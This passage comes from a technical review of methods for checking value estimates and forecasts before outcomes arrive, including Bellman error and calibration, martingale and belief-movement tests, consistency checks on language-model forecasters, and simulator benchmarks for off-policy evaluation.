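| Residual minimisation, 0.1 | 2.02, 36% | 3.50, 47% | 2.10, 37% | 5.36, 81% | 0.53, 69% |
| Residual minimisation, 0.5 | 0.09, 50% | 0.23, 63% | 0.26, 43% | 0.35, 56% | 0.07, 63% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, none | 38.96, 3% | 0.09, 1% | 0.05, <1% | 37.95, 11% | 45.58, 2% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, 0.1 | 1,375.71, 13% | 17.56, 3% | 88.75, 4% | 838.39, 11% | 137.83, 3% |
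| Fitted Q-evaluation, 0.5 | 144.04, 25% | 169.78, 22% | 35.38, 21% | 343.37, 30% | 483.69, 10% |

Fitted Q-evaluation had a higher Bellman error but a lower value error than residual minimisation on all five robots at all five noise levels, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. On HalfCheetah, increasing the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced residual minimisation's Bellman error from 2.02 to 0.09 but raised its value error from 36% to 50%. On the noisiest records, residual minimisation also gave about the same value to the expert policy and a less trained one, so it would not have helped to choose between them.

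Noisy records lack many of the steps that the expert policy would take. To remove this problem, Fujimoto and colleagues also trained estimators on a single run of 1,000 steps that included every relevant step. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.4. A network trained directly on the observed returns had a larger Bellman error, 2.76, but a smaller value error, 2.75. Ranking the estimators by Bellman error was similarly misleading on Hopper. On Ant, however, the estimator with the lowest Bellman error also had the lowest value error.

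The Bellman error was more useful for comparing estimates from the same method. Among estimates from residual minimisation, it had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.99 with the value error on the expert policy's own steps. This is probably because one method tends to produce similar biases each time. On steps from the policy with a noise level of 0.1, the correlation was negative for all five robots, ranging from −0.83 to −0.46. A tester could use the Bellman error to compare versions of one estimator on data from the policy being evaluated, but these results give little support for using it to compare different methods or to judge a policy that nobody has followed.

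### When the next step is partly chance

Outside such simulators, the same state can lead to different next states, and the records usually contain only one of them. The squared difference between an estimate and what happened next then includes random variation as well as the estimate's error.

Suppose a project is equally likely to succeed or fail next year. Success pays 10 the year after and failure pays nothing. Without discounting, the correct values are 5 now, 10 after success and 0 after failure. These estimates change by 5 in the first year and match the payoff in the second, so their average squared difference is 12.5. Estimates of 5 now, 7.5 after success and 2.5 after failure change by 2.5 in the first year and miss the payoff by 2.5 in the second, so their average is 6.25. The wrong estimates score better, however much data is used, because they make the two outcomes look more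 alike.

If a tester could restart the project and observe two independent next years, multiplying the two differences would cancel out the effect of luck on average. Researchers call the lack of a second observation the *double-sampling problem*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that, because of this problem, the squared Bellman error can't be estimated from such single-observation data without further assumptions.

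Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* that this problem partly explains why Bellman errors had performed badly in earlier work on choosing policies. To correct for it, they train a second model on 80% of the recorded histories to predict the average of the next reward plus the discounted later estimate, then compare its predictions with the original estimate on the other 20%. This worked well on problems ranging from health care to Atari games, including some where competing methods did no better than chance.

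They also prove that a small Bellman error guarantees a good policy if the tester measures the error accurately and the records cover every combination of state and action. The guarantee is very loose at long horizons. With 100 equally common combinations and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss in value of up to two million times the Bellman error. The evidence for using the method in practice therefore comes from the experiments, where it could be checked against known results.

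Another remedy is to average the differences before squaring them, so that good and bad luck cancel. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) multiplies each difference by a weight that depends on the state and then averages the results, which requires only one observed next state. The choice of weights matters because real errors can cancel too. For example, estimate B for the ferry has errors of 1.9, −1.9 and 0.1, but their plain average is only 0.03.

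### Bellman calibration

Van der Laan and Kallus average the differences among states with the same predicted value. An estimate is *Bellman calibrated* if, in each such group, the prediction equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted next prediction:

V(s) = E[R + γV(s′) | all states with the same prediction as s]

This applies the idea of calibration to outcomes that have not resolved, by using the estimate one step later in place of the outcome. The value error then has a limit with two parts, similar to the two parts of the Brier score:

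value error ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

All three errors are root-mean-square averages over the recorded states. The calibration error is the gap between each group's prediction and its average one-step target. The refinement error is the error that would remain if the tester replaced each prediction with the best possible number for its group. C equals 1 if following the policy leaves the mix of states unchanged, and grows if the policy leads to states that are rare in the records.

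A tester can reduce the calibration error without retraining the estimator:

1. Take records that played no part in building the estimate, and group their states by predicted value.
2. For each recorded step, add the reward to the discounted current value of the next state's group.
3. Give each group the average of these sums as its new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, keeping the groups fixed, until the values settle.

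If the records come from a different policy, step 2 uses the doubly robust correction from the previous section.

Suppose a company's estimator values each of its ferry routes at either 20 or 50 million. Routes in the low group earn 1.2 million a year on average. A year later, 80% of them are still in the low group and 20% are in the high group. Routes in the high group earn 4.9 million, and 90% of them stay there while 10% move to the low group. With γ = 0.9, the one-step targets are:

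low: 1.2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50) = 24.6

high: 4.9 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 50) = 47.2

The low prediction is therefore 4.6 below its target and the high one is 2.8 above. Repeating the calculation with the new values gives:

| Round | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 24.6 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 27.4 | 45.3 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 41.2 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 40.0 |

Both original predictions are wrong by 10, two to four times as much as the first one-step comparison suggested. The number of rounds matters more at longer horizons because each round removes only a fraction 1 − γ of any bias the groups share. At γ = 0.99, halving that bias takes 69 rounds.

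Recalibration cannot separate states that have the same original prediction. If half of the low group's routes serve growing towns and are worth 40, while the other half serve shrinking towns and are worth 20, recalibration still assigns 30 to all of them. Using more groups helps only if the original predictions differ, and it leaves fewer records in each group. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest setting the number of groups to roughly the cube root of the number of records, or about ten groups for a thousand records.

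Bellman calibration is also weaker than being right on average within each group. Suppose the records cover only ferries in good condition, and an estimator values every ferry at 48. The one-step target is 4.8 + 0.9 × 48 = 48, so the estimator is perfectly Bellman calibrated, even though a ferry in good condition is worth only 30. The bound doesn't limit this error, because the policy leads to states that never appear in the records, which makes C infinite. Van der Laan and Kallus describe Bellman calibration as "a minimal reliability requirement, not a guarantee of value accuracy". They also consider comparing each group's prediction with its average true value, but this is usually about as hard as estimating the value function itself.

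In their simulations, recalibration helped most when the estimates were informative but had the wrong scale. In one test, they trained an estimator on 2,000 steps from before a change in rewards and recalibrated it on 100 steps from after the change. This reduced the mean squared value error by 37%. When training had stopped too early, the reduction was about 22%.

The gains were smaller with a better-trained estimator on records from the simulated Hopper robot. The best recalibration method reduced the calibration error by 21–23%, but the error in the estimated value of each policy fell by only about 2%. Some simpler methods increased the calibration error. Better Bellman calibration is therefore poor evidence of a similar improvement in accuracy.

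### Grouping states by their expected error

*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) changes how states are grouped. The method assumes that many records from an old policy are available and that the new policy can be run for a short time. It uses the small sample from the new policy to train a model that predicts the estimator's error from the full description of the state. It then groups the old records by predicted error and adds a correction to every estimate in a group, instead of giving the whole group one value.

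In the ferry example, the error model could learn that the estimates are too low for growing towns and too high for shrinking ones. Routes with the same prediction can then get different corrections.

Morimura compared the two methods on simulated problems with known or independently estimated true values. The table gives the root-mean-square value error. The units differ between rows, so errors can be compared only within a row.

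| Problem | Original estimate | Bellman calibration | Error-guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer promotions, linear estimator | 0.360 | 0.324 | 0.298 |
| Customer promotions, neural network | 0.833 | 0.718 | 0.608 |
| Small artificial problem | 0.429 | 0.451 | 0.364 |
| HalfCheetah | 25.66 | 29.48 | 22.98 |
| Hopper | 4.95 | 5.02 | 4.58 |
| Walker2d | 7.20 | 7.44 | 6.69 |
| Video recommendations | 0.593 | 0.376 | 0.368 |

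Ordinary Bellman calibration made the estimate worse on four of these problems, even though it also had access to the new sample. This may be partly because both methods stopped after three rounds. On the small artificial problem, ten rounds reduced ordinary calibration's error to 0.392, which is lower than the original estimate's error but higher than the error-guided version's 0.347. The error-guided version's advantage also varied a lot and was only about 2% for video recommendations.

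By default, the error model learns from single steps, so it predicts the Bellman error rather than the value error. Two ferry routes may have the same Bellman error over the next year but need different corrections, because one is about to enter a state whose value the estimator badly overestimates.

Longer trajectories can reveal this difference. If a tester adds up k real rewards before using the later estimate, the check shows a fraction 1 − γ^k of any constant bias. At γ = 0.99, that is 1% after one step, 10% after ten and half after 69. With complete returns, the error model can learn the value error itself, and Morimura proves that the refinement error is then no larger than the error model's own error. With single steps, the corresponding bound is larger by a factor of at least 1/(1 − γ). It also includes a term that may not shrink with more data, because knowing a state's predicted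 error may not be enough to predict the errors of the states that follow.

The experiments showed little benefit from longer trajectories. On the three robots, training the error model on returns from windows of up to 100 steps changed the error-guided results by less than 2%. Adding the error model's predictions directly to the estimates, without grouping states, reduced the error on HalfCheetah from 25.66 to 19.81 but increased it on Hopper from 4.95 to 5.86 and on Walker2d from 7.20 to 10.59. Grouping was safer because it uses the error model only to sort states and takes the size of each correction from the larger set of records.

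These robot experiments used γ = 0.9, so rewards more than 50 steps away hardly counted. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether longer trajectories would help when most of the value lies far in the future.

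## Checking forecasts across dates, horizons and related questions

One-step checks need a record of states and rewards, which usually doesn't exist for a forecaster's judgement or a market price. But forecasters revise their forecasts, give them for several horizons and answer related questions, and all of these numbers should be consistent with one another. A tester can check their consistency long before any outcome resolves.

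### Revisions should be unpredictable

Suppose you put the chance of a new bridge opening by 2035 at 60%, but you fully expect to say 70% next month. Whatever makes you expect the rise is already a reason to say 70% today. If p_t is a good forecaster's probability at time t, the next one must equal it on average:

E[p_{t+1} | p_t] = p_t

Statisticians call a series with this property a *martingale*. For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25%. After the first toss, it is equally likely to be 50% or 0%, so the average is still 25%. The chance moves by 25 percentage points either way, but nobody could have predicted the direction.

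A tester can check this by collecting many forecasts and regressing each revision on the earlier forecast:

p_{t+1} − p_t = a + b × p_t + error

For a good forecaster, a and b are both zero apart from chance. If b is positive, high forecasts tend to rise compared with low ones. If it is negative, forecasts tend to drift back toward the middle. Here are five invented questions:

| Question | January | June | Revision (points) |
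|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | −6 |
| B | 30% | 34% | +4 |
| C | 50% | 45% | −5 |
| D | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| E | 90% | 92% | +2 |

The slope b is 0.10 and a is −4.4 points, so the regression predicts a rise of 4.6 points from 90% and a fall of 3.4 points from 10%. The standard error of b is 0.09, so the slope could easily be due to chance. With a hundred questions showing the same pattern, the standard error would fall to 0.016, and the tester could then conclude that the January forecasts were too close to the middle.

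The sample has to include questions that have already resolved. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within twenty years, with the same risk each year. If it doesn't happen in the first year (a 98% chance), the forecast should fall to 28.7%. If it does happen, the forecast jumps to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 30%, but a tester who looks only at open questions will see only falling forecasts and wrongly conclude that the revisions were predictable.

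### How language models revise while reasoning

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this regression to the steps of a language model's written reasoning. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. The slope b is the Martingale Score. With a score of 0.10, if one belief starts 50 percentage points higher than another, its next revision is 5 points higher on average.

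They tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. In each test, the model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It received instructions to question its first opinion, instructions to defend it, or no special instructions. Each cell below covers 18 combinations of model and instructions.

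| | Step by step: average score | Significantly positive | Debate: average score | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 15 of 18 | −0.01 | 0 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 11 of 18 |

Step-by-step reasoning mostly pushed the models' beliefs further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Instructions to be critical made little difference overall. DeepSeek R1 was the most resistant to entrenchment of the six models. He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but on paper review the average entrenchment score was higher with debate.

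Random noise in the first probability would push the slope below zero, so noise cannot explain the positive scores. A more serious concern is that the probabilities are the second model's estimates as an outside observer. If a model has already reached a conclusion but reveals it gradually, the observer's probability will rise predictably even though the conclusion never changed.

On forecasting questions, higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, even after adjusting for the model, the instructions and the reasoning method. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, a score near zero was associated with a Brier score slightly better than that, and a score of 0.04 with a slightly worse one. The evidence therefore comes from models that could barely forecast, and newer models have since replaced them. He et al. did not establish the same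 link for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy.

### Movement against the fall in uncertainty

Forecasters who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the two must match on average:

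expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

To see why, let a forecast change from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero. The formula also shows that movement is too large when forecasts tend to drift back toward 50%, and too small when they tend to drift away from it.

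Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities that a treaty will enter into force by 2040:

| Month | Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | – | 0.2500 |
| February | 70% | 0.0400 | 0.2100 |
| March | 40% | 0.0900 | 0.2400 |
| April | 75% | 0.1225 | 0.1875 |
| May | 45% | 0.0900 | 0.2475 |
| June | 80% | 0.1225 | 0.1600 |

Movement is 0.465 but uncertainty fell by only 0.09, so the forecast moved about five times as much as it should on average. This is suspicious, but a single series is weak evidence. Augenblick and Rabin show that a correct forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true 5% cutoff is about 1.31. A forecaster who swings back and forth by 30 percentage points each month would need 23 months to exceed 2.07 and 15 to exceed 1.31.

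Low movement in a single series is never enough evidence to reject a forecaster. In the twenty-year example above, the event has a 70% chance of never happening, in which case the forecast falls from 30% to zero in tiny steps. Total movement is then only 0.005 while uncertainty falls by 0.21, even though every forecast was correct.

For this reason, Augenblick and Rabin mainly test the average difference over many series. As a rule of thumb from simulations, they require a total movement of at least 3, because the usual significance test can fail when all the changes are tiny. They applied the test to three sources:

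| Source | Events | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events | 291 | 1.20 |
| An algorithm giving each baseball team's chance of winning during a game | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, so it seems to be a stable trait. Random errors in reported forecasts also add movement, but to explain the result they would need an implausibly large standard deviation of about 13 percentage points near 50%. Much of the excess movement on Betfair came from very small bets, and without them the excess fell to about 1%.

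Because the equality holds between any two dates, a tester can apply it today to questions about 2040. For the volunteers, the ratio was 1.32 before Augenblick and Rabin added the final outcomes. But the test is easy to pass without outcomes, which take twenty years to arrive for a twenty-year forecast. Someone who gives every event a 90% chance and never revises it has zero movement and zero fall in uncertainty. If only half of the events happen, adding the outcomes raises average movement to 0.41, against a fall in uncertainty of 0.09.

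A forecaster can also be calibrated but fail the movement test. Suppose a forecaster remembers only the latest piece of evidence but interprets it correctly. The forecasts are right on average at every level, so they are calibrated, but they keep swinging because each new piece of evidence replaces the last instead of adding to it.

The test is harder to use when the estimate is an amount of money rather than a probability. A project's estimated value could swing between 10 and 20 million many times for good reason if each step carried a small chance of an enormous gain or loss. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without information about the possible outcomes, no series of expected values is too erratic to be correct. The tester therefore needs the variance the estimator assigns to the final value, which must fall on average by the sum of the squared revisions. Limits on the outcome also help.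 If the final value must lie between 0 and 100 million and the estimate is 20 million, the squared revisions, measured in millions, should add up to no more than 80 × 20 = 1,600 on average, the equivalent of sixteen revisions of 10 million.

### What short horizons imply about long ones

Financial markets price the same thing at many horizons, such as inflation over one year and over ten. In standard models, the behavior of short-term prices limits how much long-term prices can move.

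Suppose news raises the forecast of next year's oil price by 10 dollars and the forecast for the year after by 8. If the effect keeps fading by 20% a year, the forecast for year five should rise by about 4 dollars and the forecast for year twenty by 14 cents. If the year-twenty forecast rises by 3 dollars, it has moved too much.

Giglio and Kelly (2017) tested conditions of this kind in *Excess Volatility* and found that long-term prices varied significantly more than short-term prices could justify, even after allowing for changes in the discount rates investors apply to future payments. They found violations in every market they studied: options on shares and currencies, insurance against defaults, commodity futures, and contracts on inflation and market volatility.

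This is strong evidence that long-horizon estimates can be unreliable even when large sums depend on them. But the test also depends on the model of how effects fade. Suppose that 2 of the 10 dollars in the oil example are permanent and the other 8 fade by 25% a year:

| Rise in the forecast for | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fades by 20% a year | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
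| Part of the effect is permanent | 10 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The two versions are nearly the same for three years but differ by a factor of 14 at year twenty. A large change in a twenty-year estimate may therefore be a mistake or reflect a slow process that barely shows at short horizons.

Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus (2023), in *Excess Persistence in Return Expectations*, used a test that requires fewer assumptions when applied to surveys. If forecasters expect shares to return 4% over six months and 9% over twelve, they implicitly expect about 5% over the second six months. Six months later, the tester can compare this 5% with the forecasters' new estimate for the same period.

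Gandhi and colleagues did this with a survey of professional forecasters, a survey of finance executives and expectations inferred from option prices. In all three, high implied expectations tended to be too high. For each extra percentage point of implied expectation, the later expectation fell short by another 0.19, 0.15 and 0.34 points respectively. In the 2008 financial crisis, investors thought expected returns would stay high for years, but their expectations were almost back to normal within a year.

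Noise in the implied expectations could produce the same pattern. But the expectations inferred from options also predicted the errors in the two surveys, which noise in the options data alone would not explain. The pattern accounts for only 3–6% of the variation in the errors, so it would be hard to detect from a few forecasts.

### A recipe for 1-, 5- and 20-year values

Suppose an estimator values a reforestation project at 2 million over one year, 9 million over five and 24 million over twenty. Each figure is a total of discounted benefits from the start, with γ = 0.95 per year. A tester could proceed as follows:

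1. **Fix the calendar periods.** "The next twenty years" means something different next year, so ask for values up to the end of 2027, 2031 and 2046. The policy and discount factor must also be the same throughout.
2. **Subtract.** The figures imply 7 million for years 2–5 and 15 million for years 6–20. If the project can only bring benefits, neither can be negative.
3. **Ask for the parts directly.** If the estimator gives 19 million for years 6–20 when asked about them alone, the parts add up to 28 million instead of 24.
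4. **Ask again a year later.** The same periods are now a year closer, so their values should on average have grown to 7/0.95 = 7.4 million and 15/0.95 = 15.8 million. Across many projects, regress the differences from these figures on the original estimates. Any clear slope means that the revisions were predictable.
5. **Compare the sizes of the revisions.** If estimates for years 6–20 change a lot whenever those for year 1 do, ask what would make the effect last so long. The answer should name a specific cause, such as trees that take decades to mature.

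Step 4 resembles the one-step check on learned value functions and has the same weakness. An estimator that always overvalues years 6–20 by 50% will pass it.

### Logical checks and arbitrage

Forecasts on related questions are the easiest to check because the tester can ask all the questions today. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, someone could sell the forecaster a bet on each outcome for 50 and 60 cents, with the winning bet paying a dollar. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whichever outcome occurred, keeping 10 cents. A guaranteed profit like this is called *arbitrage*.

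Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks, including:

- **Negation:** the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.
- **Consequence:** if A implies B, A cannot be more likely than B. An event is never more likely by 2030 than by 2040.
- **Conditional:** the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both.

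To compare violations across checks, they measure the profit a trader could guarantee under a logarithmic rule. Moving a probability from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. In the election example, the best trade changes the two forecasts to about 45% and 55%. If the candidate wins, the trader loses 0.107 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. The total is about 0.01, and it is the same if the candidate loses. For any pair of forecasts p for A and q for not-A, the guaranteed profit is

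−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The measure penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, also 10 points short of 100%, but the profit is 0.057, more than five times as large.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting sites.

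### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

The questions used to measure accuracy had all resolved by September 2024, after the models' training data ended, so Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
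|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A or B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The paper highlights correlations above 0.9, but only one of its 40 correlations is that high, at 0.92. The 40 cover ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency, and the highest of 40 noisy results will usually overstate the real relationship. Still, both conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, so they seem more informative than the rest.

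Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the link. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the same two sets. The combined consistency score correlated only slightly more strongly with Brier scores than MMLU error rates did, but the paper's second measure of inconsistency reached 0.85 and 0.66. All the models date from 2024, and the questions resolved within months.

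Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Testers can score consistency on these checks now and, once the questions resolve, see whether consistency predicted accuracy over several years.

If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, repairing it should make forecasts more accurate. To test this, Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the ones the trader would have chosen, such as 45% and 55% in the election example. The new forecasts were more consistent on the repaired checks, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

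The election example suggests why. The repair is certain to improve the total logarithmic score for the two questions, but only by 0.01. On the first question alone, changing 50% to 45% improves the score if the candidate loses and worsens it if the candidate wins, and the repair adds no information about which will happen.

Training can also make a model more coherent without making its answers more accurate. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning reduced the drift "without sacrificing accuracy", which means that accuracy held up but not that it improved. If a developer trains a model to pass consistency checks, passing them may therefore no longer be evidence that its answers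 are accurate.

### A consistent forecaster can be wrong about everything

A hypothetical coastal town must choose between a flood barrier and a restored wetland. A forecaster gives a 90% probability that the barrier will fail and the wetland will survive, and 10% to the reverse. The barrier survives and the wetland fails.

| By 2046 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier holds | 10% | Yes |
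| The barrier fails | 90% | No |
| The wetland survives | 90% | No |
| The barrier fails and the wetland survives | 90% | No |
| The barrier fails or the wetland survives | 90% | No |

Every forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, and the town builds the wrong defence. Yet the probabilities are consistent with each other, because they come from one coherent view of the future. If nothing relevant happens for fifteen years, the forecaster has no reason to revise them, so tests of revisions don't reveal a problem either.

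A failed check proves more than a passed one because it sets a minimum size for the error. If a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the two errors must total at least 10 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 5 or more. In the reforestation example, the 4 million discrepancy involves three figures, so at least one is wrong by 1.3 million or more, though the check doesn't show which one.

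The tester should make sure that the check is valid before blaming the forecaster. A language model wrote many of Paleka and colleagues' related questions, and although these were screened by another check, two questions meant to be opposites may still leave room for a third outcome. If the check is valid, the minimum error helps show whether a decision is reliable. For example, if an estimate must be off by at least 1.3 million and it puts one project ahead of another by only 1 million, the error could reverse the ranking.

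## Testing in simulators where the true long-run value can be computed

A failed consistency check gives a lower bound on the error. To measure the full error, a tester needs the true value, which ordinary records don't contain for actions that nobody took. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers usually test off-policy methods on artificial or partly artificial problems. In a simulator, a tester can return to the same state, take a different action and follow the consequences to the end.

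### Where the true values come from

If an environment is small and the tester knows all its probabilities, the tester can calculate the true value. The tester calculates the value of every state at the last step, uses those values to calculate the values at the step before, and continues back to the start. With 1,000 states and 1,000 steps, this takes at most about a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. But 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation make about a million states, and the work can grow with the square of the number of states.

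In larger games, exact values can still be computed near the end. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) certified such values to test an AI that plays competitive Pokémon battles. The program searches the possible continuations of a position to a limited depth and gives every unfinished one the same placeholder value, trying −1 (a loss), 0 and +1 (a win) in turn. If the position's value is the same each time, the unfinished continuations don't affect it, so the value is exact.

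In other cases, the tester has to restart the simulator from the same state many times and average the returns.

### What simulated values cost

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and leaving out the later rewards causes an error in the "true" value. If no reward exceeds 1, the rewards after step T are worth at most γ^T/(1 − γ). Bringing this bound below 1 takes about 460 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999.

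Random variation between runs adds a second source of error. Suppose two actions have success rates near one half that differ by 0.02. With n runs per action, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n), so it takes 5,000 runs per action for the gap to equal two standard errors. If each run lasts 6,900 steps, comparing the two actions takes 69 million steps.

Simulating both actions with the same random events can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, 500 paired runs estimate the difference between the actions as precisely as 5,000 unpaired ones. Over a long horizon, though, the two futures usually diverge and the correlation falls.

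The time per step varies widely. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a test of household robots with 1,000 episodes and 15.1 million simulated steps, which would take about 159 hours on eight graphics processors before optimisation. At that speed, a comparison of 69 million steps would take a month. According to *ProAct* (2026), a small language model needs 3–6 seconds to reason about and choose each action in a game. Running the same comparison one step at a time would then take 7 to 13 years.

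*ProAct* estimates a position's value quickly by having a random player finish the game many times and averaging the results. In the puzzle game 2048, over 1,000 runs take less than three seconds. However, the average is the position's value for a random player, who may have no hope of winning from a position that a good player could easily win.

### DOPE and later off-policy benchmarks

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, which tests off-policy methods on simulated robots and mazes. Each method must estimate the values of between 10 and 96 policies per task from a fixed set of records. The reference values are average returns over at least 1,000 episodes of each policy.

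The rank correlation was 0.69 in the group of tasks where the records cover many situations and the policies learned from those same records. It was 0.25 in the group where the records come from sources such as human demonstrations or random movement and the policies learned separately. No method came close to perfect on any measure.

Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, added a method that learns its own simulator from the records and runs the policy inside it. Their version predicts the parts of the next state one after another, so that a robot's joint angles fit together, whereas a standard version predicts them all at once. These are the rank correlations on five of the nine tasks in DOPE's easier group:

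| Method | Cart-pole | Cheetah | Finger | Fish | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.45 | −0.17 | 0.91 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Learned simulator, all at once | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Learned simulator, one part at a time | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Importance sampling was the best method on the humanoid and the worst on the other four tasks, so a test on only one task would have ranked it either first or last. Fu and colleagues found that when the learned simulator did badly, it gave all policies similar values, but when fitted Q-evaluation did badly, it greatly overestimated poor policies. Overestimating poor policies is the worse failure for anyone who plans to pick the policy with the highest estimate.

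Methods have improved since. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) described the energy-based transition model, a newer kind of learned simulator, as the best method on DOPE. Small errors compound when a simulator predicts one step at a time. To address this, *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) generates short stretches of behaviour as a whole and joins them end to end. It had lower error and ranked policies better than earlier methods.

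DOPE's poor scores for importance sampling partly reflect the benchmark's design. When *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used a wider range of policies and added randomness to their actions, importance sampling and doubly robust estimates became more accurate. This makes sense, because a policy that always takes one exact action will rarely match the recorded actions.

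Estimates can also rank agents fairly well while being useless as measures of their actual value. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports estimates for five versions of one language-model agent. The true success rate fell from 15% to zero while the estimated value stayed between 0.54 and 0.55, yet the rank correlation was about 0.67. The losses on held-out data that developers usually monitor had no consistent relationship with the accuracy of the estimates.

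### Critics that learn only how hard the problem is

VinePPO introduced a type of language-model benchmark in which the reference value of a partial solution comes from continuing it repeatedly. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this type from 5,000 partial solutions to about 1,000 maths problems, continuing each partial solution 20 times. They compared a standard critic with a simple baseline that assigns every partial solution to a problem, good or bad, the average success rate of 40 attempts at that problem.

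The baseline's average error was 0.164. The critic's was 0.161 on problems outside its training data, and 0.169 with another common training setting. Most of its predictions were nearly identical to the baseline's, so it had learned how hard each problem was but almost nothing about whether a solution was going well. A method that groups attempts by the intermediate numbers they have reached had a lower error, 0.136, but did no better than the baseline on science questions.

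With only 20 continuations, the reference values are noisy. If the true value is 0.5, even a perfect critic would have an average error of 0.09. This noise makes the methods look more alike than they are, but it doesn't explain why the critic's predictions matched the baseline's.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation. Standard training uses the final result R as the target for every step of a solution. For one solution with T steps and predictions v_t, the average squared error splits into two parts:

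(1/T) Σ(v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(v_t − v̄)²

Here v̄ is the solution's average prediction. The last term penalises any variation within the solution. If a critic predicts 0.2 and later 0.9 for a solution that succeeds, its error is 0.325, but predicting 0.55 both times would give an error of 0.203. With unlimited data, the correct values would still have the lowest average error, because different continuations of the same partial solution end differently. But with only a few attempts per problem, the training data rarely includes several continuations of the same partial solution.

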